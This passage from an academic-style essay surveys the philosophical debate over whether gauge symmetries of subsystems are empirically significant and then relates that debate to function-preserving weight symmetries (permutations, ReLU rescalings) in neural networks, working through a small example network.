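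General relativity gave rise to a similar disagreement. Kosso imagined an accelerating train in which loose objects slide to the back. The physics inside seems to have changed, but with the windows shuttered a passenger could attribute the sliding to gravity, and Kosso held that this restores the symmetry. Brading and Brown reply that the local symmetries of general relativity transform matter together with the metric, the field that represents spacetime geometry. Kosso's example transforms only the matter, which is not a symmetry of the theory.

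Healey's example was Faraday's cage, the charged metal enclosure that Maxwell used to argue against the reality of the electric potential. Healey asked why the cage isn't a perfect analogue of Galileo's ship for gauge transformations. He concluded that the two differ in a relevant way and that local gauge symmetry is purely theoretical. But he also accepted that in a world that obeyed electrostatics exactly, where shifts of potential are global, the cage would reveal a symmetry under those shifts. This is more than Brading and Brown allow, because a shift of potential is not a transformation of space or time.

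### Greaves and Wallace's framework

Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, reject the orthodox view. One of their objections is that global transformations are local ones in which the change is the same everywhere, so it can't be true that all global symmetries have direct significance and no local ones do. Brading and Brown avoid this objection in electromagnetism by denying direct significance to global phase changes too. Avoiding it is harder for them in general relativity, where boosts are among the local symmetries.

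Another objection starts from the fact that a physical theory with a global symmetry often gives way to a more accurate theory in which that symmetry is local. Newtonian mechanics uses its symmetry under boosts to explain Galileo's ship, and it would be odd if general relativity, the better theory, had no comparable explanation.

Their framework starts with the states of a subsystem, s, and the states of its environment, e. Combining the two gives s\*e, a state of the universe. The operation is partial because some pairs do not fit. In a theory of fields, for example, the values have to agree where the regions meet. If the potential is 5 volts just inside the boundary and 7 volts just outside, no state s\*e exists. The boundary condition of s is the set of all environment states that fit with it.

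Greaves and Wallace define symmetries for the universe as a whole and assume that they lead only to redescriptions. A symmetry σ acts on each part, so that

σ(s\*e) = σₛ(s)\*σₑ(e)

where σₛ is its restriction to the subsystem and σₑ its restriction to the environment. An experiment confined to the subsystem cannot distinguish s from σₛ(s). The reason is that σ(s\*e) describes the same world as s\*e, so the subsystem must have the same intrinsic properties in both descriptions, and those properties depend on the subsystem's state alone. The Symmetry Condition therefore holds automatically. To test the Transformation Condition, we apply σₛ to the subsystem, leave the environment as it was, and see whether σₛ(s)\*e exists and whether it describes a different world.

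A subsystem symmetry σₛ is interior if, whenever s\*e exists, σₛ(s)\*e also exists and describes the same world. It preserves the boundary of a particular state s if σₛ(s) fits every environment state that s fits. Interior symmetries preserve the boundary of every state, but other symmetries may preserve it only for some. For example, boosting a cluster of particles preserves the boundary if the particles are far from it, but not if they are close.

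Three results follow. If σₛ is interior, transforming the subsystem alone gives the original world again, so the symmetry has no direct significance.

If σₛ is not interior but preserves the boundary of s, then σₛ(s)\*e exists and in general describes a different world from s\*e. The subsystem and the environment are each intrinsically unchanged, and only the relation between them differs. This relational difference gives the symmetry direct significance.

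If σₛ does not preserve the boundary of s, the transformed subsystem no longer fits the environment state e, and we need a new state e′. Applying the same symmetry to the environment always provides one, but the result only redescribes the original world. The two worlds really differ only if measurements on the environment alone could distinguish e′ from e. They then differ in more than the relation between subsystem and environment, although observers inside the subsystem still cannot tell which world they are in.

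This analysis relies on the distinction between interior and non-interior symmetries, which depends on how we divide the world into subsystem and environment. Local symmetries, unlike global ones, include non-trivial interior transformations. If two transformations of a subsystem differ only by an interior one, they have the same physical result. The physical result of a gauge transformation therefore depends only on what it does near the boundary.

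The framework is least satisfying when the environment has to change. Suppose we apply the same symmetry to the subsystem and the environment, then make a small, unrelated change to the environment. The result is a different world whose subsystem is internally indistinguishable from the original, but it would be strange to call this an observation of the symmetry. Greaves and Wallace acknowledge that the symmetry and the change in the environment must have a principled connection, but they do not say what makes a connection principled.

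### The ship, the cage and the beam-splitter

Galileo's ship is a relational case. If the ship is isolated, boosting it preserves the boundary and changes only its motion relative to the shore. The same analysis applies in general relativity, where some of the arbitrary coordinate changes amount to a boost near the edge of an isolated system and have the same effect. This answers the worry that the explanation would fail in the more accurate theory.

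Faraday took lighted candles and electrometers into a charged cage, and they behaved as usual. Charge on a conductor spreads out until the field inside is zero, so charging the cage only raises the potential inside, by the same amount everywhere. If we treat the interior as the subsystem and raise every potential in it by 1,000 volts, the potentials no longer match those at the wall, so the environment has to change too. The experimenter changes it by putting charge on the cage's outer surface, where people outside can detect it.

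In electrostatics, shifting the potential by a constant is a global symmetry. In full electromagnetism, this shift belongs to the much larger family of transformations A → A + dχ. Transformations with χ equal to zero near the wall are interior and have no effect, while those that shift the potential at the wall by a constant correspond to charging the cage. Greaves and Wallace conclude that moving from a global to a local symmetry makes almost no difference to the status of the cage, and they disagree with Healey on this point.

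However, they do not consider the cage a close analogue of the ship, because the cage's environment has to change. Einstein's elevator is a better comparison. Inside a laboratory in free fall in a uniform gravitational field, everything behaves exactly as it would in a laboratory floating far from any mass. The symmetry gives everything inside the same extra acceleration, and the gravitational field has to come from the environment.

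The beam-splitter is more like the ship. Greaves and Wallace treat the upper half of the beam as the subsystem and the lower half as the environment. In the theory they use, a gauge transformation multiplies the electrons' wave ψ by exp(−iqχ), where q is the charge, and adds dχ to the potential. If χ is constant throughout the region that contains the upper half, dχ is zero there and the potential doesn't change. The wave is zero at the edge of the region, so the phase factor changes nothing there, and the transformed upper half still matches the unchanged lower half. But the transformation is not interior, because it would break the match in states where the wave is not zero at the edge. It therefore has direct significance, and it changes the phase of one half relative to the other.

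| Transformation of the subsystem | Does it preserve the boundary? | Change needed outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge transformation with χ = 0 near the boundary | Yes, for every state | None | The same world |
| Boost of a ship | Yes, while the ship is isolated | None | Relational difference |
| Constant phase shift of one half-beam | Yes, while ψ is zero at the edge | None | Relational difference |
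| Constant rise in potential inside a cage | No | Charge on the cage | The environment differs too |
| Uniform acceleration of a laboratory | No | A uniform gravitational field | The environment differs too |

### Whether half a beam is a subsystem

Brading and Brown had already considered transforming one of two separated parts of a wave, together with the potential in its region. They argued that if the potential becomes discontinuous where the regions meet, it is meaningless to ask about the relative phase of the two parts. If the potential remains continuous, the change is just a local gauge transformation of the whole system, which has no observable consequences.

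Greaves and Wallace reply that the dilemma relies on a hidden assumption that the transformations of the two regions must join into a single smooth function χ. An experiment gives us only the states before and after, and where ψ is zero these states carry no information about χ. We can therefore transform the upper region by one constant and the lower region by another. A smooth χ connecting the two constants would change the potential in between, which the phase-shifter does not do, so no gauge transformation of the whole system has the same effect.

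Greaves and Wallace can therefore accept the main point of Brading and Brown's analysis. They agree that the phase-shifter does not perform a gauge transformation on the whole beam. If it did, the Transformation Condition would fail. They claim only that it affects the upper half, considered alone, as a gauge transformation would.

Whether the upper half is a subsystem remains in dispute. According to Brading and Brown, a single electron passing through the apparatus is one system, and the two halves of its wave are components of that system's state. Greaves and Wallace respond that the mathematics would be identical for a classical charged field, whose parts are subsystems in the ordinary sense. They add that "subsystem" is just a word, which we should use in whatever way makes the situation clearest. The comparison with a classical field seems to me the better reply, because the other makes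 the result look like a matter of vocabulary. But accepting it means conceding that a symmetry has direct significance only relative to a way of dividing up the world, so somebody who rejects the division can consistently reject the conclusion.

### Friederich's proof

In *Symmetries and the identity of physical states*, Friederich accepts most of this framework and uses it to defend the orthodox view. The argument has three assumptions.

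1. A subsystem symmetry has direct significance if and only if it turns some state of the subsystem into a physically different state.
2. Two states s and s′ of a subsystem are physically the same if and only if s\*e and s′\*e are the same for every environment state e that fits both.
3. If two neighbouring subsystems together are in the same physical state before and after some change, then each of them separately is also in the same state as before.

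Friederich calls the third assumption "modest anti-holism". To motivate it, he imagines changing the colour of a ship's cabin. It would be absurd to think that changing the shore could return the ship and shore together to their earlier state. He thinks the same applies to boosts. Even if we boost the shore along with the ship, the pair now moves differently relative to everything else.

The proof takes any gauge transformation of a subsystem S and surrounds S with a layer M. If χ is 1 throughout S, for example, we can let it fall smoothly across M to 0 at the outer edge. The transformation of S and M together is then interior, so it leaves their combined physical state unchanged. By the third assumption, the state of S alone is also unchanged, so by the first, the transformation of S has no direct significance. Since we can extend any local gauge transformation in this way, none of them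 has direct significance. The proof does not apply to boosts because they cannot fade out with distance.

In *A puzzle concerning local symmetries and their empirical significance*, Murgueitio Ramírez accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its third assumption. To find out whether a transformation works like Galileo's boost, we have to transform S and leave its surroundings alone. The proof instead transforms S and M together, which changes nothing, and uses the assumption to draw a conclusion about S. This is like observing that boosting a ship and everything around it makes no difference, and inferring that boosting only the ship makes none either.

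Murgueitio Ramírez also argues that Friederich's examples do not support the assumption in the case where the proof relies on it. In the example of a ship, a shore and a separate island that stays put, no change to the shore can cancel the effect of boosting the ship. But the first half of the proof shows that, with gauge fields, a suitable change to M cancels the effect of transforming S.

I find this objection convincing, and I think the proof goes wrong because of how its assumptions combine. The second assumption counts a difference in S's relation to its environment as a difference in the state of S. The third requires the state of a whole to determine the state of each part. These requirements conflict if two parts can change in step, because their relation then stays the same although each has changed relative to the other as it originally was. Friederich can still reply that this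 only reveals a different conception of a physical state. He recommends "a healthy pluralism" about such conceptions, on which the proof shows what follows from one viable account. Murgueitio Ramírez rejects the pluralism and thinks that the assumption is false of gauge theories.

Friederich has also criticised the beam-splitter example directly, partly because the screen belongs to the environment and looks different when the phase-shifter is in place, so the environment has changed. Murgueitio Ramírez answers that we don't count measuring devices as part of the environment in Galileo's case either. A radar on the shore would register the ship's motion, but nobody concludes that boosting the ship changes the shore. The relative phase differs even if the two halves never meet at a screen.

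Friederich's other criticism is that the pattern on the screen does not reveal the state of the upper half. If we adjust our description elsewhere, we can assign the unshifted state to the half that passed through the phase-shifter and still predict the right pattern. Murgueitio Ramírez agrees, but points out that the same is true of velocity. We can describe the ship as going from rest to velocity v, or from −v to rest. Once we choose a description of the original situation, we can observe whether the ship's motion has changed, and likewise whether the phase has changed.

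Even with this defence, it is an open question whether gauge transformations leave the two halves unchanged if they are subsystems that meet at a boundary a finite distance away. Murgueitio Ramírez suggests avoiding this problem by treating the lower half as a fixed frame of reference at a great distance, but then the example no longer involves two interacting subsystems.

### What happens at the boundary

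The idea of a distant reference frame comes from Nicholas Teh. His paper *Galileo's Gauge* (2016) clarifies Greaves and Wallace's account with the constrained Hamiltonian formalism, a version of mechanics that picks out which transformations have no effect on observable quantities. As Murgueitio Ramírez explains it, whether a transformation has direct significance depends on how it behaves far away from the system. A "small" transformation can be smoothly deformed, far away, into no transformation at all, and it has no direct significance. A "large" transformation cannot be deformed in this way. If it also preserves the boundary conditions, it may have direct significance, in the form of a changed relation to the distant frame.

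This usually supports Greaves and Wallace. But in some theories, a transformation can have no effect at the boundary and still be impossible to undo smoothly. Similarly, a string with fixed ends may or may not be wound around a post, and its ends look the same either way. Greaves and Wallace's criterion classifies such transformations as interior because it depends only on what happens at the boundary. Friederich notes that Teh's criterion gives a different result in theories where transformations connect field configurations that cannot be deformed into each other.

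Henrique Gomes approaches the question from gauge-invariant quantities. Gomes (2019), in *Holism as the significance of gauge symmetries*, asks whether the physical states of the parts determine the physical state of the whole. If they do not, there is what he calls subsystem-holism. He writes this as

[ship and sea]⁽ⁱ⁾ = [ship] ∪₍ᵢ₎ [sea]

where the square brackets stand for everything physical about a state, with redundant description removed, and i labels the different ways of joining the parts. For a ship, the label covers the positions and velocities it can have relative to the sea. In the beam-splitter it is a single angle. The invariant facts about each half include how intense the wave is and how its phase varies from place to place within that half. They do not include how far one half is ahead of the other. This missing angle plays the same role as the gap between Rovelli's two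 fleets.

On this account, gauge-dependent descriptions have a use even though they are not true or false of an isolated system. Gomes recommends removing all redundancy from our description of the whole universe. For a subsystem, Gomes recommends choosing one representative of each internal state, but letting that representative move as a unit when we join the subsystem to something else. For instance, we can describe an isolated system of particles using coordinates centred on its centre of mass. These coordinates fix everything internal to the system, but the centre of mass can still move relative to other systems.

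Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, works out which gauge theories have this freedom. He fixes the gauge in each region and then counts the ways the regions' physical states can fit together. If there is no matter and every loop in space can shrink to a point, the states fit together in only one way, so gauge symmetry has no direct significance. If there is charged matter inside the regions but none where they meet, one phase remains free. It corresponds to a rigid transformation, which shifts the phase by the same amount throughout a region. Gomes infers that only rigid transformations, not properly local ones, have direct significance.

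This disagrees less than it seems to with Greaves and Wallace and with Gomes's own earlier paper, which answered "yes" to the question of whether gauge symmetries can have direct significance. Greaves and Wallace attribute significance to classes of local transformations that agree near the boundary. In the beam-splitter, each class contains exactly one constant phase shift, so they count one angle, as Gomes does. They treat the constant shift as a convenient representative of its class, whereas Gomes attributes the significance to the constant shift alone. The choice between these descriptions makes no difference to any experiment.

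Cases like Faraday's cage have received less attention. This is an important gap, because the cage is the example in which the gauge symmetry of classical electromagnetism has the most obvious practical effect. Gomes remarks that when Greaves and Wallace drop the requirement that the difference be purely relational, they allow an infinite-dimensional family of transformations, and it is unclear what these mean physically, if anything. Murgueitio Ramírez and Teh examined cases like the cage in a 2019 paper, one of several recent attempts to say what gauge transformations do to a subsystem with a boundary.

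### Where the debate stands

Recent work mostly assumes the relational view and applies it elsewhere. Borsboom and De Haro (2026), in *Global Gauge Symmetry Breaking in the Abelian Higgs Mechanism*, argue that global gauge transformations are physical when a system has boundary conditions, and that the remaining local ones are redundant. They also adopt Teh's distinction between two senses of "gauge", which removes some of the confusion. The word can be a formal term for a mathematically defined group of transformations, or it can mean that a transformation has no physical effect. The claim that a gauge transformation has direct significance is a contradiction in the second sense, but in the first it is a substantive claim that could be true.

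They mention the Josephson effect, in which an electric current flows between two superconductors and depends on the difference between their phases. This is useful evidence because each superconductor is clearly a separate object, so Brading and Brown's doubt about half-beams does not arise in the same form. But again, only the difference in phase has an effect.

Borsboom and Dupont (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions*, say the consensus of the past two decades is that symmetries gain physical significance only across a boundary between subsystems. They probably overstate the agreement. The works they cite for this consensus include those of Greaves and Wallace, Teh, and Gomes, but not those of Brading and Brown or Friederich. Their paper extends the relational view to non-gauge symmetries, such as the symmetry between "up" and "down" in a magnet.

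*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (Gryb 2025) identifies gauge structure with whatever in a description the dynamical laws leave undetermined. On this definition, boosts are gauge symmetries of a closed cabin, which makes the ship case more like the case of gauge fields. Whether a boost counts as gauge then depends partly on whether we are describing the cabin alone or the cabin together with the shore.

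Both sides still agree that transforming the entire universe by a symmetry has no observable result, and that boosting a ship relative to the shore does. They also agree that a gauge transformation has no observable result if it fades out before the boundary and we can smoothly undo it. They accept that the phase-shifter moves the bands on the screen, and that the bands depend on the phase of one half of the beam relative to the other. Both therefore deny that the experiment reveals an absolute phase for either half.

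## Which weight changes leave a feedforward network's function unchanged

The swap and the rescaling of the example network are cases of one general rule. The rule determines which features of the hidden layers vary across an orbit and how they vary, so we need it before we can ask whether transforming part of a network is like boosting a ship.

### The transformation rule

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove the rule for feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its activations to the next. Hidden layer i has weight matrix Wᵢ and bias vector bᵢ, and the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. The last layer, k, has no activation function.

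For each hidden layer we choose an invertible matrix Aᵢ, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. We require that Aᵢ can move from before the activation function to after it, possibly in a changed form φ(Aᵢ):

σ(Aᵢz) = φ(Aᵢ)σ(z) for every vector z

The following change then leaves the network's output the same on every input:

Wᵢ → Aᵢ Wᵢ φ(Aᵢ₋₁)⁻¹ and bᵢ → Aᵢ bᵢ

The first layer has no hidden layer before it, so W₁ becomes A₁W₁. The last layer only undoes the change made in the layer before it, so Wₖ becomes Wₖ φ(Aₖ₋₁)⁻¹ and bₖ stays the same.

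The inserted factors cancel as an input x passes through the network. Let u₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁) be the first layer's original activations. After the change, they become σ(A₁W₁x + A₁b₁) = σ(A₁(W₁x + b₁)) = φ(A₁)u₁. The second layer's new weight matrix ends in φ(A₁)⁻¹, which cancels φ(A₁), so the layer outputs σ(A₂(W₂u₁ + b₂)) = φ(A₂)u₂, where u₂ is its original activation vector. The same cancellation happens at each later layer, and the last weight matrix removes the final factor.

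In the example network, W₁ has the rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), and W₂ is (3, 1). A₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 in the rescaling and exchanges the two coordinates in the swap.

The derivation also shows that hidden activations are equivariant, since layer i's activations change from uᵢ to φ(Aᵢ)uᵢ.

### Which matrices an activation function allows

The matrices that can move through σ in this way form what Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of σ. The table below gives this group for several activation functions. Most entries come from their paper, and the one for tanh follows the survey by Zhao and colleagues. A permutation is a matrix that only reorders the neurons.

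| Activation function | Matrices allowed before it | Form they take after it |
|---|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | All invertible matrices | Unchanged |
| Sigmoid, eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) | Permutations | Unchanged |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Permutations | Unchanged |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive scalings | Unchanged |
| tanh | Permutations with sign changes | Unchanged |
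| Gaussian bell curve | Permutations with sign changes | The signs disappear |
| Power zᵈ, with d above 1 | Permutations with non-zero scalings | Each entry raised to the power d |

The last two rows show why the rule needs φ. If the activation function is z² and we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by −3, its activation grows by a factor of 9, so we must divide its outgoing weights by 9. A bell curve has the same height at z and −z, so flipping the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and bias requires no change to its outgoing weights.

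We can derive the ReLU row in two steps. Suppose one row of A has the entries a₁, a₂ and so on, and the same row of φ(A) has the entries c₁, c₂ and so on. For this row, the requirement on A is

σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …) = c₁σ(z₁) + c₂σ(z₂) + …

Taking the slope of both sides with respect to z₁ gives

a₁σ′(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …) = c₁σ′(z₁)

The right-hand side depends only on z₁. If a₁ and a₂ were both non-zero, we could change the left-hand side by varying z₂ alone, because the slope of a nonlinear function is not constant. Each row of A therefore has only one non-zero entry, and these entries are in different columns because A is invertible. So A can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one. This step works for every function in the table except the linear one.

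For ReLU, we need a nonzero number a and a number c such that ReLU(az) = c × ReLU(z) for every z. Setting z = 1 gives c = ReLU(a). If a were negative, c would be 0, but at z = −1 the left-hand side would be −a, which is positive. So a must be positive, and then c = a.

Whether a network has a rescaling symmetry depends on the exact activation function. GELU's graph looks like a smoothed ReLU, but GELU lacks ReLU's rescaling symmetry. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, so rescaling by a positive number λ would require the ratio Φ(λz)/Φ(z) to be the same for every z. This ratio approaches 1 as z grows, so it would have to equal 1 everywhere, which is true only if λ is 1. For normally distributed inputs and a large λ, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that the typical difference between GELU(λz) and λ × GELU(z) is about 0.127λ, so the mismatch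 isn't tiny. Rescaling symmetries can therefore change a neuron's scale in a ReLU network but not in a GELU network.

The table covers only linear maps, so it omits symmetries that also shift the next layer's bias. The sigmoid has one because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If a sigmoid neuron has outgoing weight v, we can flip the signs of v and of the neuron's incoming weights and bias, then add the original v to the next layer's bias, without changing the output. Some ReLU networks also have symmetries that do not come from any choice of the matrices Aᵢ.

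### A rotation that fails

Shalizi left open how much of the rotation problem remains when activation functions are nonlinear. The derivation above answers this for the linear maps in the table. In a ReLU layer, the only rotations that still leave the network's function unchanged are those that just reorder the neurons.

We can check this by rotating the hidden layer of the example network by 45 degrees. Before the rotation, the hidden layer's sums at the input (1, 3) are 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and 3. ReLU turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), and the output is 3 × 0 + 3 = 3.

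If we rotate (−1, 3) by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, we get about (−2.83, 1.41). ReLU turns this into (0, 1.41), and rotating back gives (1, 1). The output is now 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. Without ReLU, the two rotations would cancel. ReLU prevents this because it sets negative coordinates to zero, and the rotation changes the values of the coordinates.

No choice of outgoing weights would make the rotated network compute the original function. A ReLU neuron's activation bends only where the sum inside it is zero, and a weighted sum of neurons can bend only where at least one of them does. The original output bends along the lines x2 = 2x1 and x2 = 0, but the rotated neurons bend along x1 = x2 and x1 = 0.

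Godfrey and colleagues made a similar comparison on a five-layer image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell much less when the matrix was a permutation with positive scalings than when it was a random rotation, with or without a reflection. This fits the rule, since the later layers can fully undo the matrix in the first case. The experiment is less direct evidence than the calculation above because it measures how well later layers adapt after more training.

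Rotations are not symmetries here because ReLU treats each coordinate separately. Zhao and colleagues describe an activation function that instead multiplies the whole vector z by a number that depends only on the vector's length, so every rotation is a symmetry of a layer that uses it. Rotations are also symmetries wherever a network multiplies two matrices with no activation function between them, as attention heads do.

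### Counting the equivalent settings

A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and these counts multiply across layers because we can order each layer independently. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, so a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion equivalent settings from reordering alone. (The number is smaller if some neurons have identical weights, since swapping them gives the same setting.) With tanh, we can also flip the sign of each neuron, which multiplies the count for a layer by 2ⁿ, so a layer of ten tanh neurons has about 3.7 billion equivalent settings.

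ReLU adds one continuous scaling symmetry per neuron. According to Godfrey and colleagues, the symmetry group for a layer of n ReLU neurons consists of n! separate n-dimensional pieces, one for each ordering of the neurons. The pieces are separate because no continuous path of symmetries connects one ordering to another.

The example network has six weights and two hidden neurons that can each be rescaled, so four numbers remain that rescaling does not affect. These are the products of the weights along each path from an input to the output. The paths through h1 give 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 3 = −3, and those through h2 give 0 and 1. Swapping the neurons exchanges the two pairs.

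Other common components make orbits larger still. Batch normalisation divides the sum inside each neuron by its standard deviation over a batch of data, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by 10 has no effect even if we leave the outgoing weights alone. Godfrey and colleagues find that a ReLU network with batch normalisation has two independent scales per neuron, because we can also rescale the normalisation layer's own adjustable parameters. Classifiers usually end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Zhao and colleagues point out that we can therefore add the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix.

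### Weights as links on a chain

The rule closely resembles one in lattice gauge theory, a version of gauge theory in which a grid of points replaces continuous spacetime. The textbook chapter *Lattice gauge theory* presents the formulation that the physicist Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974. Each link between neighbouring points i and j carries an element Uᵢⱼ of the gauge group, such as a phase or a matrix. Multiplying the elements along a path gives the element for the whole path. As *Preserving gauge invariance in neural networks* (2021) explains, the links describe how to carry a quantity from one point to the next, which is also what a connection does in continuous space. A gauge transformation chooses a group element Gᵢ at each point and changes each link as follows:

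Uᵢⱼ → Gᵢ Uᵢⱼ Gⱼ⁻¹

For ReLU, φ(A) = A, so the rule for weights becomes Wᵢ → AᵢWᵢAᵢ₋₁⁻¹, which has the same form. *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories* (Jefferson and Ramakrishnan, 2026) develops this comparison for the permutation symmetry of networks with random, untrained weights. It treats each layer as a point on a one-dimensional chain and each weight matrix as the link between two points.

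The comparison is simplest for a deep linear network, where Aᵢ can be any invertible matrix. Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024), in *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, give the rule for this case and require the matrices at the input and output to be the identity. Without biases, the network's function is the product Wₖ…W₂W₁, in which the inserted matrices cancel. Hashimoto and colleagues compare this kind of product to an open Wilson line, the product of the links along a path with two ends.

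If the matrices are square and invertible, this end-to-end product is the only invariant. In the linear version of the example network, W₁ is invertible, so we can choose A₁ = W₁⁻¹. This turns the first layer into the identity and W₂ into W₂W₁ = (6, −2). The new network still computes 6x₁ − 2x₂, and its weights depend on the original weights only through their product. Any other weights with an invertible first layer and the same product reduce to the same two matrices, so a symmetry connects them to the original.

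The ReLU network has a smaller symmetry group than the linear network, so more of its properties are invariant. The coefficient −2 in the linear network is the sum of two path products, −3 through h1 and 1 through h2. A general change of basis in the linear network preserves only this sum, while rescaling in the ReLU network preserves each term. The ReLU network therefore has invariant facts about how the computation divides among its neurons, which the linear network lacks.

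### Local and global choices

Jefferson and Ramakrishnan call the permutation symmetry local, in the physicist's sense, because we can choose a different permutation for each layer. Hashimoto and colleagues also call rescaling local, but because rescaling one neuron affects only the weights attached to it.

This freedom does not extend to the input and output, because reordering the input pixels or the output classes changes the function. Hidden-layer symmetries therefore resemble gauge transformations that change nothing at the boundary of a region. All sides of the physics debate agree that these transformations have no direct empirical significance if we can smoothly undo them.

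Shared weights reduce the freedom further. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix W at every step. Using different permutations at different steps would generally require a different matrix at each step. To keep a single matrix, we must use the same permutation P throughout, so the symmetry is global across steps and transforms the weights as W → PWP⁻¹.

Residual connections also tie the choices together, because they add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the block produces (5, 0), so the sum is (6, 2). If we swap the coordinates of the block's output but not those of its input, the sum is (1, 2) + (0, 5) = (1, 7), which is not a reordering of (6, 2). If we swap both, we get (2, 1) + (0, 5) = (2, 6), the original sum with its coordinates swapped. Godfrey and colleagues prove that using one matrix for all the layers that residual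 connections join preserves the function, though they do not claim this is the only way to preserve it. The choices for layers inside a block remain independent, so a residual network can have both global and local symmetries.

### Where the likeness to gauge theory stops

In a spacetime lattice with two or more dimensions, links can form closed loops. Lattice theories use the products around the smallest loops to represent the field strength, and the Aharonov–Bohm effect also depends on a closed loop. A network's layers form a chain, where a path can only go forwards and back along the same links, so, as Jefferson and Ramakrishnan note, there is no field strength and no equation of motion for the weights. They expect this to change if training time is added as a second dimension, but leave that for future work.

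Hashimoto and colleagues apply the word "spacetime" to neural ODEs, models in which activations change continuously with depth rather than layer by layer. They treat depth as time and the space of possible activations as space. They then prove that the small changes to such a model that preserve its function correspond exactly to small, smooth coordinate changes that leave the input and output in place and keep depth running forwards. General relativity has the same kind of coordinate freedom. The mathematical parallel is substantial, but "spacetime" here describes one model's internal calculation, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the gauge field has no dynamics of its own in a single dimension.

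The weights also differ from link variables, which belong to the gauge group. In the example network, W₁ is not a permutation with positive scalings and W₂ is not square, so neither belongs to the group. On an open chain whose links all belong to the group, we can turn every link except one into the identity. We could do this to the linear network because its group contains every invertible matrix, but not to the ReLU network. Most of the information in a ReLU network's weights is therefore not gauge freedom.

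Another difference is that the group depends on a designer's choice of activation function. Replacing ReLU with GELU removes the rescaling symmetry, and removing the activation function enlarges the group to all invertible matrices. Physicists also choose a group when they propose a theory, but experiments can show that they chose the wrong one, whereas a designer can be wrong about which activation function a network has only by misreading the code.

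One reason for calling the electric potential empty also does not apply to network weights. Dirac's argument relied on the fact that Maxwell's equations do not determine how the potential evolves. A training algorithm, however, calculates each new weight setting from the current one and the data, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. Hashimoto and colleagues remark that picking the initial weights already amounts to choosing a gauge. Someone who thinks a network's variant features are empty therefore has to argue that no measurement reveals them or that we can do without them.

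### What researchers mean by "gauge"

Most authors who apply the word "gauge" to weights mean a redundancy in the description of a function. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, uses it this way for transformers. Terin does so for the rescaling of ReLU neurons, and notes that the redundancy acts in parameter space rather than spacetime. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, call the group of function-preserving changes to attention weights the "gauge group", and *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) follows their usage. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan mean something closer to the physicist's formal sense, since they build a theory with a local symmetry and links that transform as that symmetry requires.

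*Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (Ferko, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes redundancies from symmetries that hold only statistically. Rotating a network's inputs is equivalent to changing its first weight matrix, which generally gives a different function. But if the weights are random and Gaussian, the distribution of possible networks stays the same, and this constrains the average relations between outputs. A redundancy leaves each network's output unchanged, so it provides no such constraint. The paper therefore compares it to a gauge symmetry, but allows that it may still affect training.

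Some machine-learning papers use "gauge" for a property of the data. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) mentions work on data from curved surfaces, where the gauge is a choice of coordinate axes at each point. *Preserving gauge invariance in neural networks* concerns networks whose inputs are configurations of a physical gauge field. Neither usage implies anything about whether a network's weights are redundant.

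Hashimoto and colleagues, who are the most explicit about what the comparison assumes, say that parameter redundancies can be interpreted as gauge symmetries if we regard a model's function as the physical observable. The emptiness argument depends on a very similar assumption, that every observation of a network is an observation of its outputs. Calling these symmetries "gauge" therefore doesn't independently support the argument.

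## Transforming one part of a network and not the rest

We can build a counterpart of Galileo's ship by cutting a network at a hidden layer. The weights up to and including that layer, which we call the front, correspond to the ship, and the later weights, the back, correspond to the shore. None of the works cited here applies Greaves and Wallace's framework to networks, so the comparison is new, but the facts about symmetries behind it come from Godfrey and colleagues.

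### The front as ship and the back as shore

By the transformation rule, a symmetry changes the activation vector a at the join only through the matrix we choose for that layer, so a symmetry that reorders only earlier layers is interior. In the example network, suppose an additional, earlier layer has two neurons with activations x1 and x2. We can swap these neurons if we also swap the columns of W₁, whose rows become (−1, 2) and (1, 0). The activations h1 and h2 stay the same at every input, so the swap makes no difference to any back we attach. We can't undo a swap smoothly, which complicates some physical theories, but here we can check directly that the front computes what it did before.

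Swapping the two neurons at the join is different. At the input (1, 3) the front's activations are (0, 3), and the back computes 3a1 + a2, so the output is 3. If we swap the neurons in the front and leave the back alone, the activations become (3, 0) and the output is 9. There are four combinations:

| Output at (1, 3) | Original back, 3a1 + a2 | Swapped back, a1 + 3a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original front, a = (0, 3) | 3 | 9 |
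| Swapped front, a = (3, 0) | 9 | 3 |

Swapping both halves restores the original output, and swapping only the back has the same effect as swapping only the front. Similarly, adding the same velocity to a ship and the shore leaves their relative velocity unchanged, and describing the ship as moving east is equivalent to describing the shore as moving west.

The swap therefore meets Brading and Brown's Transformation Condition, which requires an observable difference. It wouldn't if the back computed a1 + a2, because then no input would reveal the swap. Even with the original back, some inputs, such as (1, 1), don't reveal it. Both neurons have activation 1 there, so the output is 4 either way.

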